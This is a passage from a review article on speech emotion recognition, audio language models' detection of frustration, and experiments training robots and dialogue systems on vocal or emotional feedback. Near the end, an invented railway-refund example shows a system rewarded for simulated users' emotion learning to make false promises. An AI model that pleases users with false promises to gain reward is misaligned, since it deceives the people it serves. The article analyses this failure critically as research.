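These differences were modest. Ma and colleagues report effect sizes as epsilon squared, which is roughly the share of a feature's variation associated with the difference between groups. The largest value for any feature of the sound was 0.093, for how much the sound spectrum fluctuated in low-satisfaction compared with high-satisfaction conversations. Loudness variability came close, at 0.090.

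A measure based on the transcript did about twice as well, with an effect size of 0.20. It was the number of different words a person used divided by the total number of words, and it was lowest in the negative conversations. But this ratio tends to fall as people talk longer, because they reuse common words, and the negative conversations were longer. It would also fall if a participant had to keep repeating a command that the assistant ignored. So the measure may reflect that the assistant wasn't working rather than how the user felt about it.

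The researchers also looked for correlations between acoustic features and ratings of trust, satisfaction and attractiveness. The correlations they list range from −0.20 to −0.26, so each feature accounts for about 4 to 7 per cent of the variation in a rating. None was statistically significant after they corrected for the large number of features tested. The correlations are negative, so lower ratings went with more high-frequency energy, as in the comparison between groups, but the researchers describe the opposite relationship in their discussion.

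Even this might not come entirely from the speakers. White noise also adds high-frequency energy to a recording, and the researchers had put white noise into the voices of B and C, the worse assistants. Participants used their own equipment at home, so if some used loudspeakers, their microphones could have picked up the noise. That would have made the recordings with B and C sound harsher however the person spoke.

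#### The classifier

Ma and colleagues then trained several classifiers to sort the recordings into the three groups from acoustic features. The best was right 76 per cent of the time, compared with about a third for guessing. They conclude that speech might be a reasonable alternative to questionnaires.

That conclusion is too strong, because the three groups closely matched the three assistants. The researchers report that 41 of the 49 people had a positive experience with A, 39 had a neutral one with B and 44 had a negative one with C. A rule that ignored the voice and always answered "positive" for A, "neutral" for B and "negative" for C would have been right for 124 of the 147 conversations, or 84 per cent. The classifier could have reached 76 per cent by detecting which assistant a person was using, from background noise or from speech disrupted by long delays, without detecting satisfaction.

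An assistant that learns from its users' reactions has a harder task, because it has to distinguish a good reply from a slightly worse one that the same system gives in the same voice and after the same delay.

The 76 per cent also doesn't measure how well the classifier would do with a new user. The researchers divided the data into five parts, with the same proportions of the three groups in each, and repeatedly trained on four parts and tested on the fifth. They don't report testing it only on people whose recordings were all kept out of training. In van Rijn and Larrouy-Maestri's data on acted emotion, models did far worse on new speakers than on speakers from their training data.

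The parts may have shared recordings. A fifth of 147 recordings is 29 or 30, but neither number can give the 74.56 per cent accuracy reported for the last part, so the researchers probably cut the recordings into shorter pieces. If pieces of one conversation ended up in both training and testing, the classifier could have matched the conversation to the label it had already learned.

The experiment is still some evidence that people speak differently to an assistant that barely works. A company could use this difference to find faults, such as a microphone problem that makes users repeat themselves. Because the assistants differed in delay, manner, sound quality and error handling, the experiment can't show which of these changed people's voices, or whether displeasure was the cause.

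#### Tone and words together

A voice assistant always has the user's words, so analysing tone is only worthwhile if it adds something to them. In *It's not only what is said, but how* (February 2026), Ravi, Meyer and colleagues measured the emotions that users expressed in their tone and in the content of their speech, and related both to satisfaction. They ran three laboratory experiments, with 97, 97 and 109 participants, using devices that were voice-only or also had other ways of interacting, such as a screen. The tasks varied in how pleasant and how complex they were, and the third experiment looked at how human-like the device seemed.

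Luo and colleagues cite this work as showing that tone predicts satisfaction beyond the emotion in the words. The abstract of *It's not only what is said, but how* makes a more cautious claim, that emotions expressed through tone and content can explain differences in satisfaction between devices and contexts. To show that tone adds something, a study has to report how much better words and tone together predict satisfaction than words alone. The abstract gives neither that figure nor any other effect size, so a developer can't tell whether tone would improve the prediction by a useful amount. Tone can also only help an assistant that detects it, and the audio language models that Luo and colleagues tested mostly failed to do so when the frustration was mild.

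The emotions in tone also came from software, not from the participants' own accounts. An earlier conference abstract, *It´s not only what you say, but also how you say it!* (2025), describes the method as capturing the emotions users experienced, while the journal version refers to the emotions they expressed. The later wording is safer because voices matched self-reports poorly in MuSE. iMotions sells the software as part of a product and employs one of the four researchers, Divya Seernani. This is a reason to replicate the result with different software, though it doesn't make the result wrong.

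IQS's *Consumers’ Adoption and Usage Behavior with AI-Powered Tools* (2026), which summarizes lead researcher Ravi's doctoral thesis at the university, reports that both tone and content influenced satisfaction, but that it remained unclear when and why each one matters. If a user sighs and says "fine", an assistant would need to know this to decide whether to go by the sigh or the word.

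## Tests of emotion recognisers and audio language models

A developer could use either of two kinds of model to judge the tone of that "fine". A speech emotion recogniser is trained only to label or score emotion. An audio language model can answer many kinds of questions about a recording, but it may have had little training on emotion.

### How a recogniser works

Early recognisers used measurements that researchers had chosen, such as pitch and loudness. Current ones usually start with a large neural network that has already learned general patterns from a lot of speech without emotion labels. In *Label Authority in Speech Emotion Recognition*, for example, Giordano, Giacomelli and colleagues (2026) passed each recording through such a network, which turned every short stretch of sound into 1,024 numbers. In the simplest version, they averaged these numbers over the whole clip and trained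 a small second network to convert the averages into one score per emotion. The recogniser then picked the emotion with the highest score. They left the large network unchanged, but many developers also train theirs further on emotional speech.

They used 60 per cent of the clips for training, 20 per cent to choose which stage of training to keep, and 20 per cent for the test. No speaker appeared in more than one part, so the score measures how well the recogniser does with new speakers. The score was unweighted average recall (UAR), the standard measure since the field's first public contest in 2009.

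Bigger networks no longer improve emotion recognition much. Triantafyllopoulos, Batliner and Schuller (2025), in *Charting 15 years of progress in deep learning for speech emotion recognition*, tested 43 audio models on podcasts and on German children's speech, and found that progress had levelled off since the arrival of transformers, the type of network behind today's language models. Transformers judged valence much better than earlier networks, but later work traced the improvement to the words, which transformers extract from the sound along with the tone. A recogniser can therefore rely on what people say even without a transcript.

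### Intended and perceived emotion in the same clips

Giordano and colleagues studied how much a recogniser's score depends on the choice of label. They used Emozionalmente, a collection of 6,902 clips in which 431 people acted six emotions or spoke neutrally in Italian. Five listeners had judged each clip, so every clip has both the emotion the speaker intended and the labels the listeners gave it.

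The best recogniser of the emotion that speakers intended had an unweighted average recall (UAR) of 0.825. For the emotion that most listeners chose, the best UAR was 0.746. Guessing would give 0.14 in both cases.

The figure is lower because the listeners' choice is harder to predict, not because training on it makes a worse recogniser. When the researchers tested all the recognisers against the listeners' choices, those trained on intended emotions averaged 0.739 and those trained on listeners' choices averaged 0.731. The listeners' choice is harder to predict because the vote was often close. All five listeners agreed on only about a quarter of the clips. The recogniser matched the listeners on 92 per cent of the unanimous test clips, but on only 48 per cent of those where two or more emotions tied for first place. The researchers settled ties by a fixed order of emotions, so the "correct"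 answer for those clips was partly arbitrary.

The recogniser was better than the listeners at identifying the emotion the speakers intended. A single listener's answer matched the intended emotion 66 per cent of the time, and the most popular of five answers matched it 79 per cent of the time. But the recogniser had trained on more than 4,000 labelled clips from the same collection, so it could learn how people act emotions in this exercise. The researchers also picked the best versions by their scores on the test clips, which makes both UAR figures slightly too high.

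A recogniser can also learn the whole spread of votes instead of only the winner. If three listeners hear joy and two hear surprise, the training target is 0.6 for joy and 0.4 for surprise. The researchers measured how far the predicted probabilities q were from the votes p with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is 0 when the two are identical:

D(p‖q) = Σ_c p_c · log(p_c / q_c)

Recognisers trained on the winning emotion averaged 1.22 on this measure, and those trained on all the votes averaged 0.51, although their UAR was nearly the same. An assistant could use such probabilities to tell when listeners would disagree about a tone, and ask the user instead of guessing. The probabilities would still reflect only listeners' opinions, which were a poor guide to the speakers' own ratings in MuSE.

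### From acted speech to podcasts

Podcast guests aren't assigned an emotion to act out. Their feelings are often mild or mixed, and they sound neutral much more often than afraid or disgusted. MSP-Podcast is the main collection of such unacted speech, and at least five people rate each clip.

*Audio System One Model* (Bellver-Soler, Martín-Fernández and colleagues, 2026) compared many models on the same 3,113 podcast clips, using eight categories, and scored them by macro-F1. For each emotion, precision P is the share of the model's guesses of that emotion that are right, and recall R is the share of that emotion's clips that the model finds. F1 is 2PR / (P + R), and macro-F1 is the average F1 over all emotions. A perfect model scores 1. Two general audio models that the researchers describe as near chance scored 0.08 and 0.11.

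| Model | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|
| DeepSER, a recogniser that also makes its own transcript | 0.400 |
| ASOM, the researchers' own recogniser | 0.383 |
| ASOM with a transcript | 0.402 |
| WavLM, a speech network trained further on podcast emotions | 0.333 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, the best audio language model without emotion training | 0.311 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni-3B without emotion training | 0.256 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni-3B trained on 169,000 podcast clips | 0.357 |

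Even the best of these is far from reliable. The figures aren't directly comparable with those from Emozionalmente, which uses a different measure and different categories, but one recogniser in the study, emotion2vec+, allows a closer comparison. It scored 0.235 on the podcasts and averaged 0.667 on 21 other collections, many of them acted. Its developers had trained it on a dataset that includes 17 of those 21. On the other four its scores were close to ASOM's, so much of its apparent skill came from having trained on the collections it was tested on.

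The models' confidence was also unreliable. Bellver-Soler and colleagues measured how much probability each model gave to the answers listeners had chosen. All six audio language models without emotion training did worse than a program that ignores the recording and always gives each emotion a probability equal to its overall frequency. If one of these models gives an 80 per cent chance that the user is angry, an assistant should not assume the figure is accurate.

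ASOM agreed with listeners much better on the two scales, with a concordance correlation coefficient (CCC) of 0.67 for activation and 0.74 for valence. The higher score for valence is surprising, since simple acoustic measurements capture activation better than valence. The speakers' words may be part of the reason, because ASOM processes sound with part of Whisper, a speech-to-text program.

Words also helped in the most recent large contest on podcast speech. *The Interspeech 2025 Challenge on Speech Emotion Recognition in Naturalistic Conditions* attracted 93 research teams, and its organisers, Naini, Goncalves and colleagues (2025), highlight systems that combined audio and text models. According to *Developing a High-performance Framework for Speech Emotion Recognition in Naturalistic Conditions Challenge* (2025), the test set left out clips whose raters could not agree on an emotion.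 In this respect the test was easier than everyday use, where an assistant also hears users whose emotions are ambiguous.

Accuracy also varies widely between studies, according to *Speech emotion recognition in conversations using artificial intelligence* (2025), which pooled results from 27 articles. The paper raised concerns about bias, incomplete reporting and disagreement among the people who labelled the data. A high score in one study is therefore weak evidence that the same method would do well elsewhere.

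### From English to Mandarin

Halmai and Gosztolya (2026), in *How Language-Independent Are Emotional Attributes?*, trained a recogniser on 104 hours of English from MSP-Podcast and tested it on Taiwanese Mandarin from BIIC-Podcast. BIIC-Podcast's creators copied MSP-Podcast's methods, so differences in recording and rating should matter less than usual.

On the clips used during development, the English recogniser, without any Mandarin training, had a CCC only about 0.05 to 0.1 below that of a recogniser trained on 102 hours of Mandarin, for both activation and valence. The researchers then trained the English recogniser further on small amounts of Mandarin. On the final test clips, it matched the all-Mandarin recogniser on activation with two hours of Mandarin speech and on valence with 20 hours.

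But matching the all-Mandarin recogniser on valence, or how positive or negative people sounded, is a low bar. Even after training on 102 hours of Mandarin speech, that recogniser had a CCC of only 0.27 for valence, compared with 0.55 for activation. Halmai and Gosztolya suspect that the underlying network had learned mostly from English speech, but they can't easily check this. A company that used such a recogniser in Taiwan might find that it judged fairly well how excited users sounded, but poorly whether they sounded pleased.

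### Women's and men's voices

*ERM-MinMaxGAP* (Pang, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tested whether audio language models recognise emotion equally well in women and men. The test used clips from the television comedy *Friends*, with dialogue in English, German and Japanese, and seven emotion labels. The table gives the difference in accuracy between female and male speakers, in percentage points, when the models received only the sound. The paper reports the size of each gap but not which sex had the higher accuracy.

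| Model | English | German | Japanese |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voxtral-Mini-3B | 7.9 | 4.2 | 1.4 |
| GPT-4o mini audio | 5.9 | 3.0 | 2.1 |
| Kimi-Audio-7B | 5.6 | 2.1 | 1.5 |
| Qwen2-Audio-7B | 1.8 | 3.3 | 7.2 |
| Ultravox 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 1.8 |

A model's gap in one language doesn't predict its gap in another. Voxtral was the most uneven in English and among the most even in Japanese, while Qwen2-Audio showed the reverse pattern. Ultravox looked fair mainly because it was bad at recognising anyone's emotions, with an accuracy of 18 to 33 per cent.

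Most of these gaps could be due to chance. The English test had 501 clips of women and 459 of men. With samples of that size, a model equally accurate for both would often show a gap of several points, up to about six, and only the largest gaps in the table are bigger than that. A comedy also has a small main cast, so a gap between women and men may partly reflect differences between a few actors.

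A written transcript made the models more accurate in most cases but did not reliably close the gaps. In English, it reduced Voxtral's gap from 7.9 to 2.5 points but increased Ultravox's from 0.5 to 7.3.

Pang and colleagues also trained Qwen2-Audio with a penalty on the largest difference between the sexes in any of the three languages. In German, its accuracy rose from 28 to 51 per cent, but the gap in accuracy between women and men grew from 3.3 to 9.2 points. When the researchers instead compared the share of women's and men's clips that the model recognised for each emotion, the average difference had fallen from 12.1 to 3.1 points. A developer could therefore report that the training made the model fairer or less fair in German, depending on the measure chosen.

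In *Explainable Speech Emotion Recognition*, Ogunnubi, Li and Schuller (2026) found indications of gender bias in specialised recognisers too, specifically in two that they had trained on acted English speech. Unequal errors between groups matter more once an assistant learns from them, because they can make it serve one group's preferences better than another's.

### Neutral words in an emotional voice

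The tests so far don't show whether an audio language model gets its answer from the voice or from the words. Chen, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Audio LLMs Really LISTEN, or Just Transcribe?*, built a test called LISTEN to separate the two. It has four conditions:

- neutral words in an emotional voice, such as "It's eleven o'clock" spoken angrily
- words and voice that express the same emotion
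- words and voice that conflict, taken from sarcastic lines in television programmes
- sounds without words, such as laughs, sighs and breathing

The neutral sentences are the best test of whether a model uses tone, because the same sentence is spoken with many different emotions and only the voice distinguishes them. When words and voice agree, a model can find the answer in the words alone. On those clips Gemini 2.5 Pro, then one of Google's leading models, did about equally well from a transcript (38.8 per cent) and from the audio (37.6 per cent). The sarcastic clips require more than the literal words, but a model can score well on them by detecting that the words aren't meant literally and always answering "ridicule". Gemini 2.5 Pro put a large share of these clips under "ridicule" and some of the rest under "frustration".

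The table gives the accuracy, in per cent, of the five models that could process sound and of two baselines that require no skill.

| Condition | Random guess | Always the most common answer | Gemini 2.5 Pro | All five models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral words | 12.5 | 16.9 | 34.9 | 16.5–34.9 |
| Matching words | 6.7 | 26.5 | 37.6 | 30.7–42.4 |
| Conflicting words | 10.0 | 39.0 | 36.9 | 35.8–38.5 |
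| No words | 12.5 | 32.6 | 15.7 | 15.7–22.7 |

Gemini 2.5 Pro's 34.9 per cent on neutral words was the best result in that condition. To check that it did not come from a lucky preference for certain answers, Chen and colleagues calculated the accuracy a model would have if its answers were unrelated to the clips. If p_i is the share of the model's answers that name emotion i and q_i is the share of clips that express it, this accuracy is

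Σ_i p_i · q_i

For Gemini 2.5 Pro it was 12.8 per cent, so the model got some information from the voice. But it still labelled far too many clips "neutral", even though they came from actors trying to make the emotion clear.

The models did even worse on non-verbal sounds. All five would have scored higher by always giving the most common answer. People usually recognise emotion better in such sounds than in speech, although Chen and colleagues did not test people on these clips. In late 2025, an assistant built on one of these models would have learned little about a user's emotions from a sigh.

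Adding a transcript to the audio lowered Qwen2.5-Omni-7B's accuracy on neutral words from 34.0 to 19.8 per cent, presumably because the written words made it even more likely to answer "neutral". Gemini 2.5 Pro improved instead, to 41.7 per cent.

Bellver-Soler and colleagues found a similar reliance on words in 2026. On the podcast clips, Qwen2.5-Omni-7B kept 84 per cent of its macro-F1 when it received only a transcript. On 17 collections where the words don't indicate the emotion, mostly recordings of actors speaking fixed sentences, the best audio language model without emotion training scored 0.281 and ASOM scored 0.419. On four collections where the words do indicate the emotion, the best audio language model scored 0.550 and ASOM scored 0.494.

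A model that relies on words also picks up the biases of text-based models. *Reinforcing Stereotypes of Anger* (2025) examined 2.7 million tweets from the Los Angeles area and found that emotion models predicted more anger and less joy in neighbourhoods with more African American residents. The correlations were modest (0.27 for anger and −0.10 for joy), and people in different neighbourhoods may write about different things. The result still gives developers a reason to check whether an assistant that works mainly from a transcript also predicts anger because of a speaker's dialect.

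### Frustrated users and unchanged answers

The models tested in LISTEN are now old. In a November 2026 experiment, Luo and colleagues tested newer ones, including Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash and Meta's Muse Spark 1.3, on frustration, a milder and more ordinary emotion. They took 353 tasks from existing tests of knowledge, science, mathematics and following instructions, so each had an answer they could check. Each task had four versions, combining neutral or frustrated wording with a neutral or frustrated voice. A commercial speech synthesiser produced all 1,412 recordings, called VoxAffect, using 55 voices and keeping the same voice for all four versions of a task.

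The synthesiser was asked for a "strongly frustrated and impatient" voice but produced a mild one. One recogniser gave the frustrated version a higher activation score in 76 per cent of pairs, but valence scores hardly differed between versions. Another, emotion2vec+, labelled 82 per cent of the frustrated-sounding clips as neutral.

Ten listeners judged excerpts from 50 tasks with neutral wording. Their accuracy across the frustrated and neutral voices was 65.3 per cent, compared with 50 per cent for always answering "neutral". They labelled 56 per cent of the frustrated-sounding excerpts as frustrated, but also 25 per cent of the neutral-sounding ones. None of the eight models labelled more than 2 per cent of the frustrated-sounding excerpts as frustrated.

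The models could detect emotion in a voice if the emotion was strong enough. As a check, Luo and colleagues played them neutrally worded sentences that 24 actors had spoken with intense anger. The table shows how often each model chose the label "frustrated" for the angry voices and for the full-length, mildly frustrated clips. The last column shows how much the frustrated voice changed each model's accuracy on the tasks, in percentage points.

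| Model | Acted anger | Mild frustration, neutral words | Change in task accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 92% | 0.8% | +0.6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 75% | 1.1% | +3.0 |
| MiMo-V2.6-Pro | 96% | 1.6% | −0.9 |
| MiMo-V2.6-Flash | 95% | 1.7% | +7.7 |
| Doubao-Seed-2.0-Lite | 100% | 0.5% | −2.6 |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 21% | 0.0% | +1.0 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | 73% | 0.0% | −0.6 |
| MiMo-Audio-7B | 97% | 3.1% | −2.0 |

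A high score on acted anger is thus no guide to how a model will handle an annoyed customer who stays polite.

Words had a far larger effect. When the words expressed frustration and the voice was neutral, the models labelled the voice "frustrated" in 40 to 75 per cent of clips, although they were instructed to ignore the words and judge only the tone. For some models, the voice had more effect when the words also expressed frustration. An assistant built on such a model could recognise "Why do I have to ask this twice?" as a complaint, but would almost always miss the annoyance in a flat "fine".

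#### What the probes found

Luo and colleagues could look inside the two models with public weights, Qwen2.5-Omni-7B and MiMo-Audio-7B. They trained simple classifiers, called probes, on each model's internal numbers. If a probe can distinguish the frustrated voice from the neutral one, those numbers contain information about the difference, regardless of the model's answer.

The frustrated clips tended to be shorter, so the researchers balanced the comparison to stop a probe from succeeding on length alone. In the part of the models that first processes sound, the probes picked the frustrated clip from a pair 67 and 69 per cent of the time, where chance is 50. At the point where the model produces its answer, accuracy fell to 61 per cent for Qwen2.5-Omni-7B and 54 per cent, no better than chance, for MiMo-Audio-7B.

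The probes were only modestly successful, and 18 ordinary acoustic measurements worked about as well. The probes had also been trained on labelled examples of this distinction, while the models had to answer without any. So the result shows that the signal is present inside these two models, but not that a better instruction would get them to use it correctly.

#### Why the same answer is not proof of robustness

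A good assistant should notice that a user is frustrated and still answer correctly. The steady accuracy of seven of the eight models doesn't show that they can do both, because a text-only assistant with a perfect transcript would be just as steady without hearing the user's tone. Luo and colleagues therefore ask both whether the model detects the frustration and whether its answers change.

| | Answers stay the same | Answers change |
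|---|---|---|
| Model detects frustration | Robust | Frustration affects the answers |
| Model does not detect it | No evidence either way | The voice affects the answers in some other way |

With frustrated wording, all eight models belong in the top left because they detected the frustration and their accuracy changed by less than four points. With the frustrated voice, seven belong in the bottom left. They didn't detect the frustration, so nobody knows what they would do if they did. The exception is MiMo-V2.6-Flash, whose accuracy rose by 7.7 points even though it almost never reported any frustration. So asking a model what it detects won't always reveal what influences it.

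The experiment covers only one emotion, in English, from one synthesiser, and real people may show frustration differently. The correct label is the instruction given to the synthesiser, since there was no speaker to feel anything, so the results concern only the expression of emotion.

### Training models to use the voice

Since some models contain information about tone that they don't use, further training might help. Peng, Nuchged and Yao (2026), in *Beyond the Transcript*, first measured how much models gain from a recording beyond its words. They had a synthetic voice read out the transcript of each recording, which kept the words but removed the original tone and background sound. The gain is the difference in accuracy between the two:

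S = accuracy with the original recording − accuracy with the synthetic reading

They tested 19 open models and Gemini 3.1 Pro. On questions about a recording as a whole, such as who is speaking or what emotion they express, the open models averaged 46.7 per cent, with a gain of 9.8 points. Gemini 3.1 Pro reached 75.3 per cent, with a gain of 27.7 points. It evidently gets a good deal of information from the sound, yet it missed nearly all the mild frustration in VoxAffect. The questions about whole recordings cover much more than emotion, and many may involve plainer differences than a slightly impatient tone.

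Probes again found information that the models did not use in their answers, this time in Gemma-4 12B and Qwen2.5-Omni-7B. A probe in one of Gemma's early layers identified which of two stretches of speech was higher in pitch 98 per cent of the time, while Gemma's own answers were right 49 per cent of the time, no better than chance. The probe had the advantage of being given the start and end of each stretch.

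Peng and colleagues then trained both models on about 104,000 questions about 219 hours of audio, adjusting only the layers in which such information fades. Most of the audio came from audiobooks, and the emotional speech was acted. They added a second set of questions, about content, and penalised the models for departing from their original answers to these. Accuracy on questions about the whole recording rose from 35 to 54 per cent in Gemma and from 57 to 70 per cent in Qwen, while accuracy on questions about the words changed by at most a point. Without the penalty, accuracy on questions about the words fell by 10.5 points in Gemma and 5.6 in Qwen.

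The improvement did not carry over reliably to conversation. On seven tests of emotion and sarcasm in conversation, in formats that the training had not covered, Qwen's average score rose by 4.3 points and Gemma's fell by 4.1. These tests are closer to what a voice assistant has to do than most of the others.

Training directly on listeners' votes looks more promising. Bellver-Soler and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Omni-3B on the podcast clips, and its macro-F1 rose from 0.156 to 0.374 on the 17 collections with uninformative words, none of which were used in the training. The model therefore learned something about voices that applies beyond podcasts, at least to the mostly acted speech in those collections.

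Yang, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *ParaS2S*, remove the shortcut from the training data. They train models to describe speech using sentences that are each spoken in several tones, such as "I just bumped into my ex" said with surprise or sadness. The words are the same in each version, so a model can't learn the right labels from them.

As this kind of training spreads, more models will detect mild frustration, and their answers may start to depend on it. Luo and colleagues therefore recommend retesting each new version, since a model that gave the same answers only because it missed the tone may answer differently once it detects the tone.

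## Experiments that train systems on vocal or emotional feedback

A system can learn from tone of voice without naming the emotion in it. Kim and Scassellati (2007), in *Learning to refine behavior using prosodic feedback*, built a humanoid robot called Nico that learned how to wave from the voice of a human tutor. Nico could swing its elbow in nine ways, which differed in width and speed. After each wave, the tutor commented. Software took 15 measurements of the comment's prosody, found the three most similar examples among earlier recordings of the same person, and used them to classify the comment as approval or disapproval. A learning algorithm then adjusted its estimate of how good that wave was. Over a series of trials, Nico arrived at the wave the tutor wanted.

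This experiment is close to the easiest possible case for learning from vocal feedback. The tutor spoke to judge the wave, so the software did not have to work out what the approval was about or whether it reflected a preference. The software had also learned from this tutor's voice, which avoided the differences between speakers that make unfamiliar voices hard to interpret. Kim and Scassellati demonstrated the result with only one speaker.

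Even people who are deliberately teaching don't always behave as such a system assumes. *How people talk when teaching a robot* (Kim, Scassellati and two colleagues, 2008) divided teachers' remarks into direction before the robot acted, guidance while it signalled what it was about to do, and feedback afterwards. A program that treats every remark as a judgment of the last action will misinterpret the first two kinds. The teachers' feedback also changed over time and depended on what the learner had done before. For example, a teacher might praise the first success warmly and the tenth hardly at all, and a standard learning algorithm would then rate the action lower than before.

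Laughter can be a more direct signal if the system's job is to be funny. In *How to Shape the Humor of a Robot*, Weber, Ritschel and colleagues (2018) built a robot that learned which jokes to tell using only the audience's laughs and smiles, and compared it with a non-learning version in a study with 24 participants. People listen to jokes in order to laugh, so little inference is needed to get from their feelings to their preferences. With most other requests to an assistant, the user's voice shows less directly whether the assistant met the user's goal.

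### Teachers who could say only "yes" or "no"

Knierim, Mitra and colleagues (2024), in *Prosody as a Teaching Signal for Agent Learning*, tested more teachers and compared their voices with an objective measure of how well the learner was doing. Fourteen people each had to get a small on-screen robot to pick up a nut and take it to a squirrel while avoiding three bombs. They could say only "yes" and "no". The researchers told them that the robot would respond to how they said the words and asked them to speak as if to a two-year-old.

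A second participant, who could hear the teacher but saw only an empty grid, steered the robot with the arrow keys, so the robot itself learned nothing. The researchers had a person steer it because they wanted to know how people use their voices with a learner that responds to tone, and they did not have one yet. In early trials with a robot that followed a fixed path, teachers tended to suppress their vocal signals. Users may do the same with an assistant once they notice that it ignores their tone.

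To judge each move, Knierim and colleagues calculated its advantage:

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

V(s) is the number of points the robot can expect from situation s if it plays perfectly from then on. Q(s, a) is the number it can expect if it first makes move a and then plays perfectly. Suppose the robot has the nut and is three steps from the squirrel, a delivery earns 10 points, and each step loses 1 point. Perfect play earns 10 − 3 = 7 points. A step towards the squirrel keeps the total at 7, so its advantage is 7 − 7 = 0. A step away makes the whole trip five steps long and lowers the total to 5, so its advantage is 5 − 7 = −2. Both steps have the same immediate reward, −1, and differ only in their advantage.

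An assistant's answers could in principle have advantage values too. If the railway owes no refund, a clear and correct refusal might have an advantage of 0 however much it disappoints the user, because no better answer exists.

#### Weak links between voice and advantage

The teachers' voices tracked the advantage poorly. Loudness and energy (a closely related measure of sound strength) correlated significantly with it for only three of the 14 teachers, at 0.15, 0.25 and −0.25, and there was no significant correlation across the whole group. Pitch tracked the advantage for one teacher, and the length and repetition of words did not track it for any. The researchers corrected strictly for the number of tests, which may have hidden some weak correlations. Still, the negative correlation is a problem for any system that applies a single rule to everyone.

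Even the positive correlations may have little to do with tone. The researchers multiplied each measurement by +1 for a "yes" and by −1 for a "no" before calculating the correlations. A teacher who used the right words in a flat voice would still have produced a positive correlation, because every "yes" would be positive and every "no" negative. This makes it more surprising that so few teachers showed one. The robot moved every 1.25 seconds, so some feedback may have arrived too late and been counted towards the wrong move.

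The teachers said "no" more loudly than "yes". The two words differed significantly in loudness for 13 of the 14 teachers, and in pitch for seven. Some of the difference in loudness may come from the words themselves, because "yes" ends in a hiss, which is usually quieter than a vowel. The teachers also said "yes" more often than "no".

#### Adding prosody to a learning algorithm

Knierim and colleagues then tested whether prosody would help a program learn the task. They used TAMER, an algorithm that learns to predict the teacher's feedback on each possible move and picks the move with the best predicted feedback. It spread each "yes" or "no" over the last three moves, because the teacher could have meant any of them. One version treated feedback as only positive or negative. In the other, the strength of the feedback depended on its loudness, energy and pitch, which the researchers standardised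 for each teacher.

They ran both versions on recordings of the four sessions with complete logs. In three of the four, the version with prosody chose the best move in significantly more situations. Its average over the four sessions was also higher, but not significantly. The program never moved the robot itself, so the test doesn't show how teachers would have reacted to its choices.

Prosody may have helped, despite being so weakly related to the advantage, because the louder "no" counted for more, which would have offset the teachers' habit of saying "yes" more often. A fixed extra weight on every "no" might then have worked just as well, without any measurement of the voice. The researchers compared prosody only with a version that gave both words equal weight, so they cannot rule this out.

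People whose jobs involved more teaching or training also tended to get the robot to its goal in fewer steps. Someone asking about a cancelled train is not trying to teach the assistant anything, so her voice may be less informative than even an inexperienced teacher's.

### One player and three Atari games

In a separate experiment, Knierim and colleagues had one person play three Atari games for ten minutes each while saying "yes" or "no". They analysed the two words separately this time, so the correlations reflect the tone alone. The table gives the correlation between the pitch of each word and the points gained around when the player said it. The last two columns give the average scores of programs that learned from the player's recordings, first without the voice and then with it.

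| Game | "Yes" | "No" | Score without voice | Score with voice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ms. Pac-Man | 0.13 | −0.12 | 414 | 663 |
| Seaquest | 0.20 | −0.77 | 679 | 704 |
| Space Invaders | 0.37 | −0.38 | 1,235 | 1,781 |

A higher-pitched "yes" went with more points and a higher-pitched "no" with fewer. Both correlations were significant in Seaquest and Space Invaders, but neither was in Ms. Pac-Man. Loudness showed no consistent pattern, although it had been more informative than pitch for the few teachers in the grid game whose voices tracked the advantage.

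The player's words indicated whether something good or bad had happened, and the pitch gave some indication of how good or bad it was. This fits the evidence that acoustic measurements capture activation better than valence. But when a user sighs and says "fine", the word doesn't reliably indicate whether the reaction is good or bad.

The programs learned through a method called T-REX, which trains a reward model on pairs of stretches of play, one better than the other. It uses the same kind of formula as preference learning from pairs of answers. To include the voice, the researchers added pairs of stretches in which the player had said the same word. If the reward model gives the two stretches total rewards of R_m and R_n, and the player's pitch was p_m and p_n, the added part of the training uses the quantity

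[1 / (1 + |R_m − R_n|)] / (t₀ + |p_m − p_n|)

The constant t₀ keeps the denominator from getting too small. The numerator is largest when the predicted rewards are equal, and the denominator is smallest when the pitches are equal. Training therefore pushes the rewards of two stretches closer together if the player said the same word in both, and pushes harder if the pitch was similar.

Scores improved in all three games, but the vocal feedback included words as well as pitch, and the researchers did not test the words alone. They also trained each program three times and reported only the best result, which makes the reported scores more dependent on luck. With only one player, the experiment cannot show whether the method would work for someone whose pitch changes less, or changes for other reasons.

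### A simulated user's emotion as reward

LUSTER, the system in *All Learning Has an Emotional Basis, So Does Task-Oriented Dialogue*, learns from the emotions of simulated users who want information or a booking. The conversations are text-only. After each reply from LUSTER, the simulator produces the user's next message and labels the user's emotion as satisfied, excited, neutral, apologetic, fearful, dissatisfied or abusive. Each label is converted to a score of +1, 0 or −1.

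LUSTER drafts several replies at each turn and calculates an "emotion advantage" for each one:

emotion advantage = (score − mean score of the drafts) / standard deviation of the scores

The advantage here compares a reply only with the other drafts, not with perfect play as in the grid game. If all the drafts get the same score, the system learns nothing from them. An invented example with the railway refund shows how this works.

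| Draft reply | Simulated user's next emotion | Score | Emotion advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falsely promises a refund | Satisfied | +1 | +1.51 |
| Refuses, and offers to find the next train | Neutral | 0 | +0.30 |
| Refuses, with a long explanation | Dissatisfied | −1 | −0.90 |
| Refuses in one sentence | Dissatisfied | −1 | −0.90 |

Because one of the drafts contains a false promise, the system mainly learns to make false promises. If none of them did, the offer to find the next train would have an advantage of +1.41, and the system would learn a better way to deliver bad news.

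To discourage this, LUSTER also rewards the system for completing the task, based on whether it provided the requested information, found something that met the user's requirements and made any booking the user needed. The researchers tested the two rewards separately and together on a small Llama model that had already learned to imitate human operators and to label emotions. They ran 3,000 simulated conversations for each version. Sentiment is the average emotion score, from −1 to +1, and the last column shows how often replies left out or invented details.

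| Reward | Task success | Sentiment | Errors in details |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (imitation only) | 54.7% | 0.342 | 1.50% |
| Emotion | 49.0% | 0.404 | 2.19% |
| Task success | 56.9% | 0.339 | 1.89% |
| Both | 58.0% | 0.352 | 1.71% |

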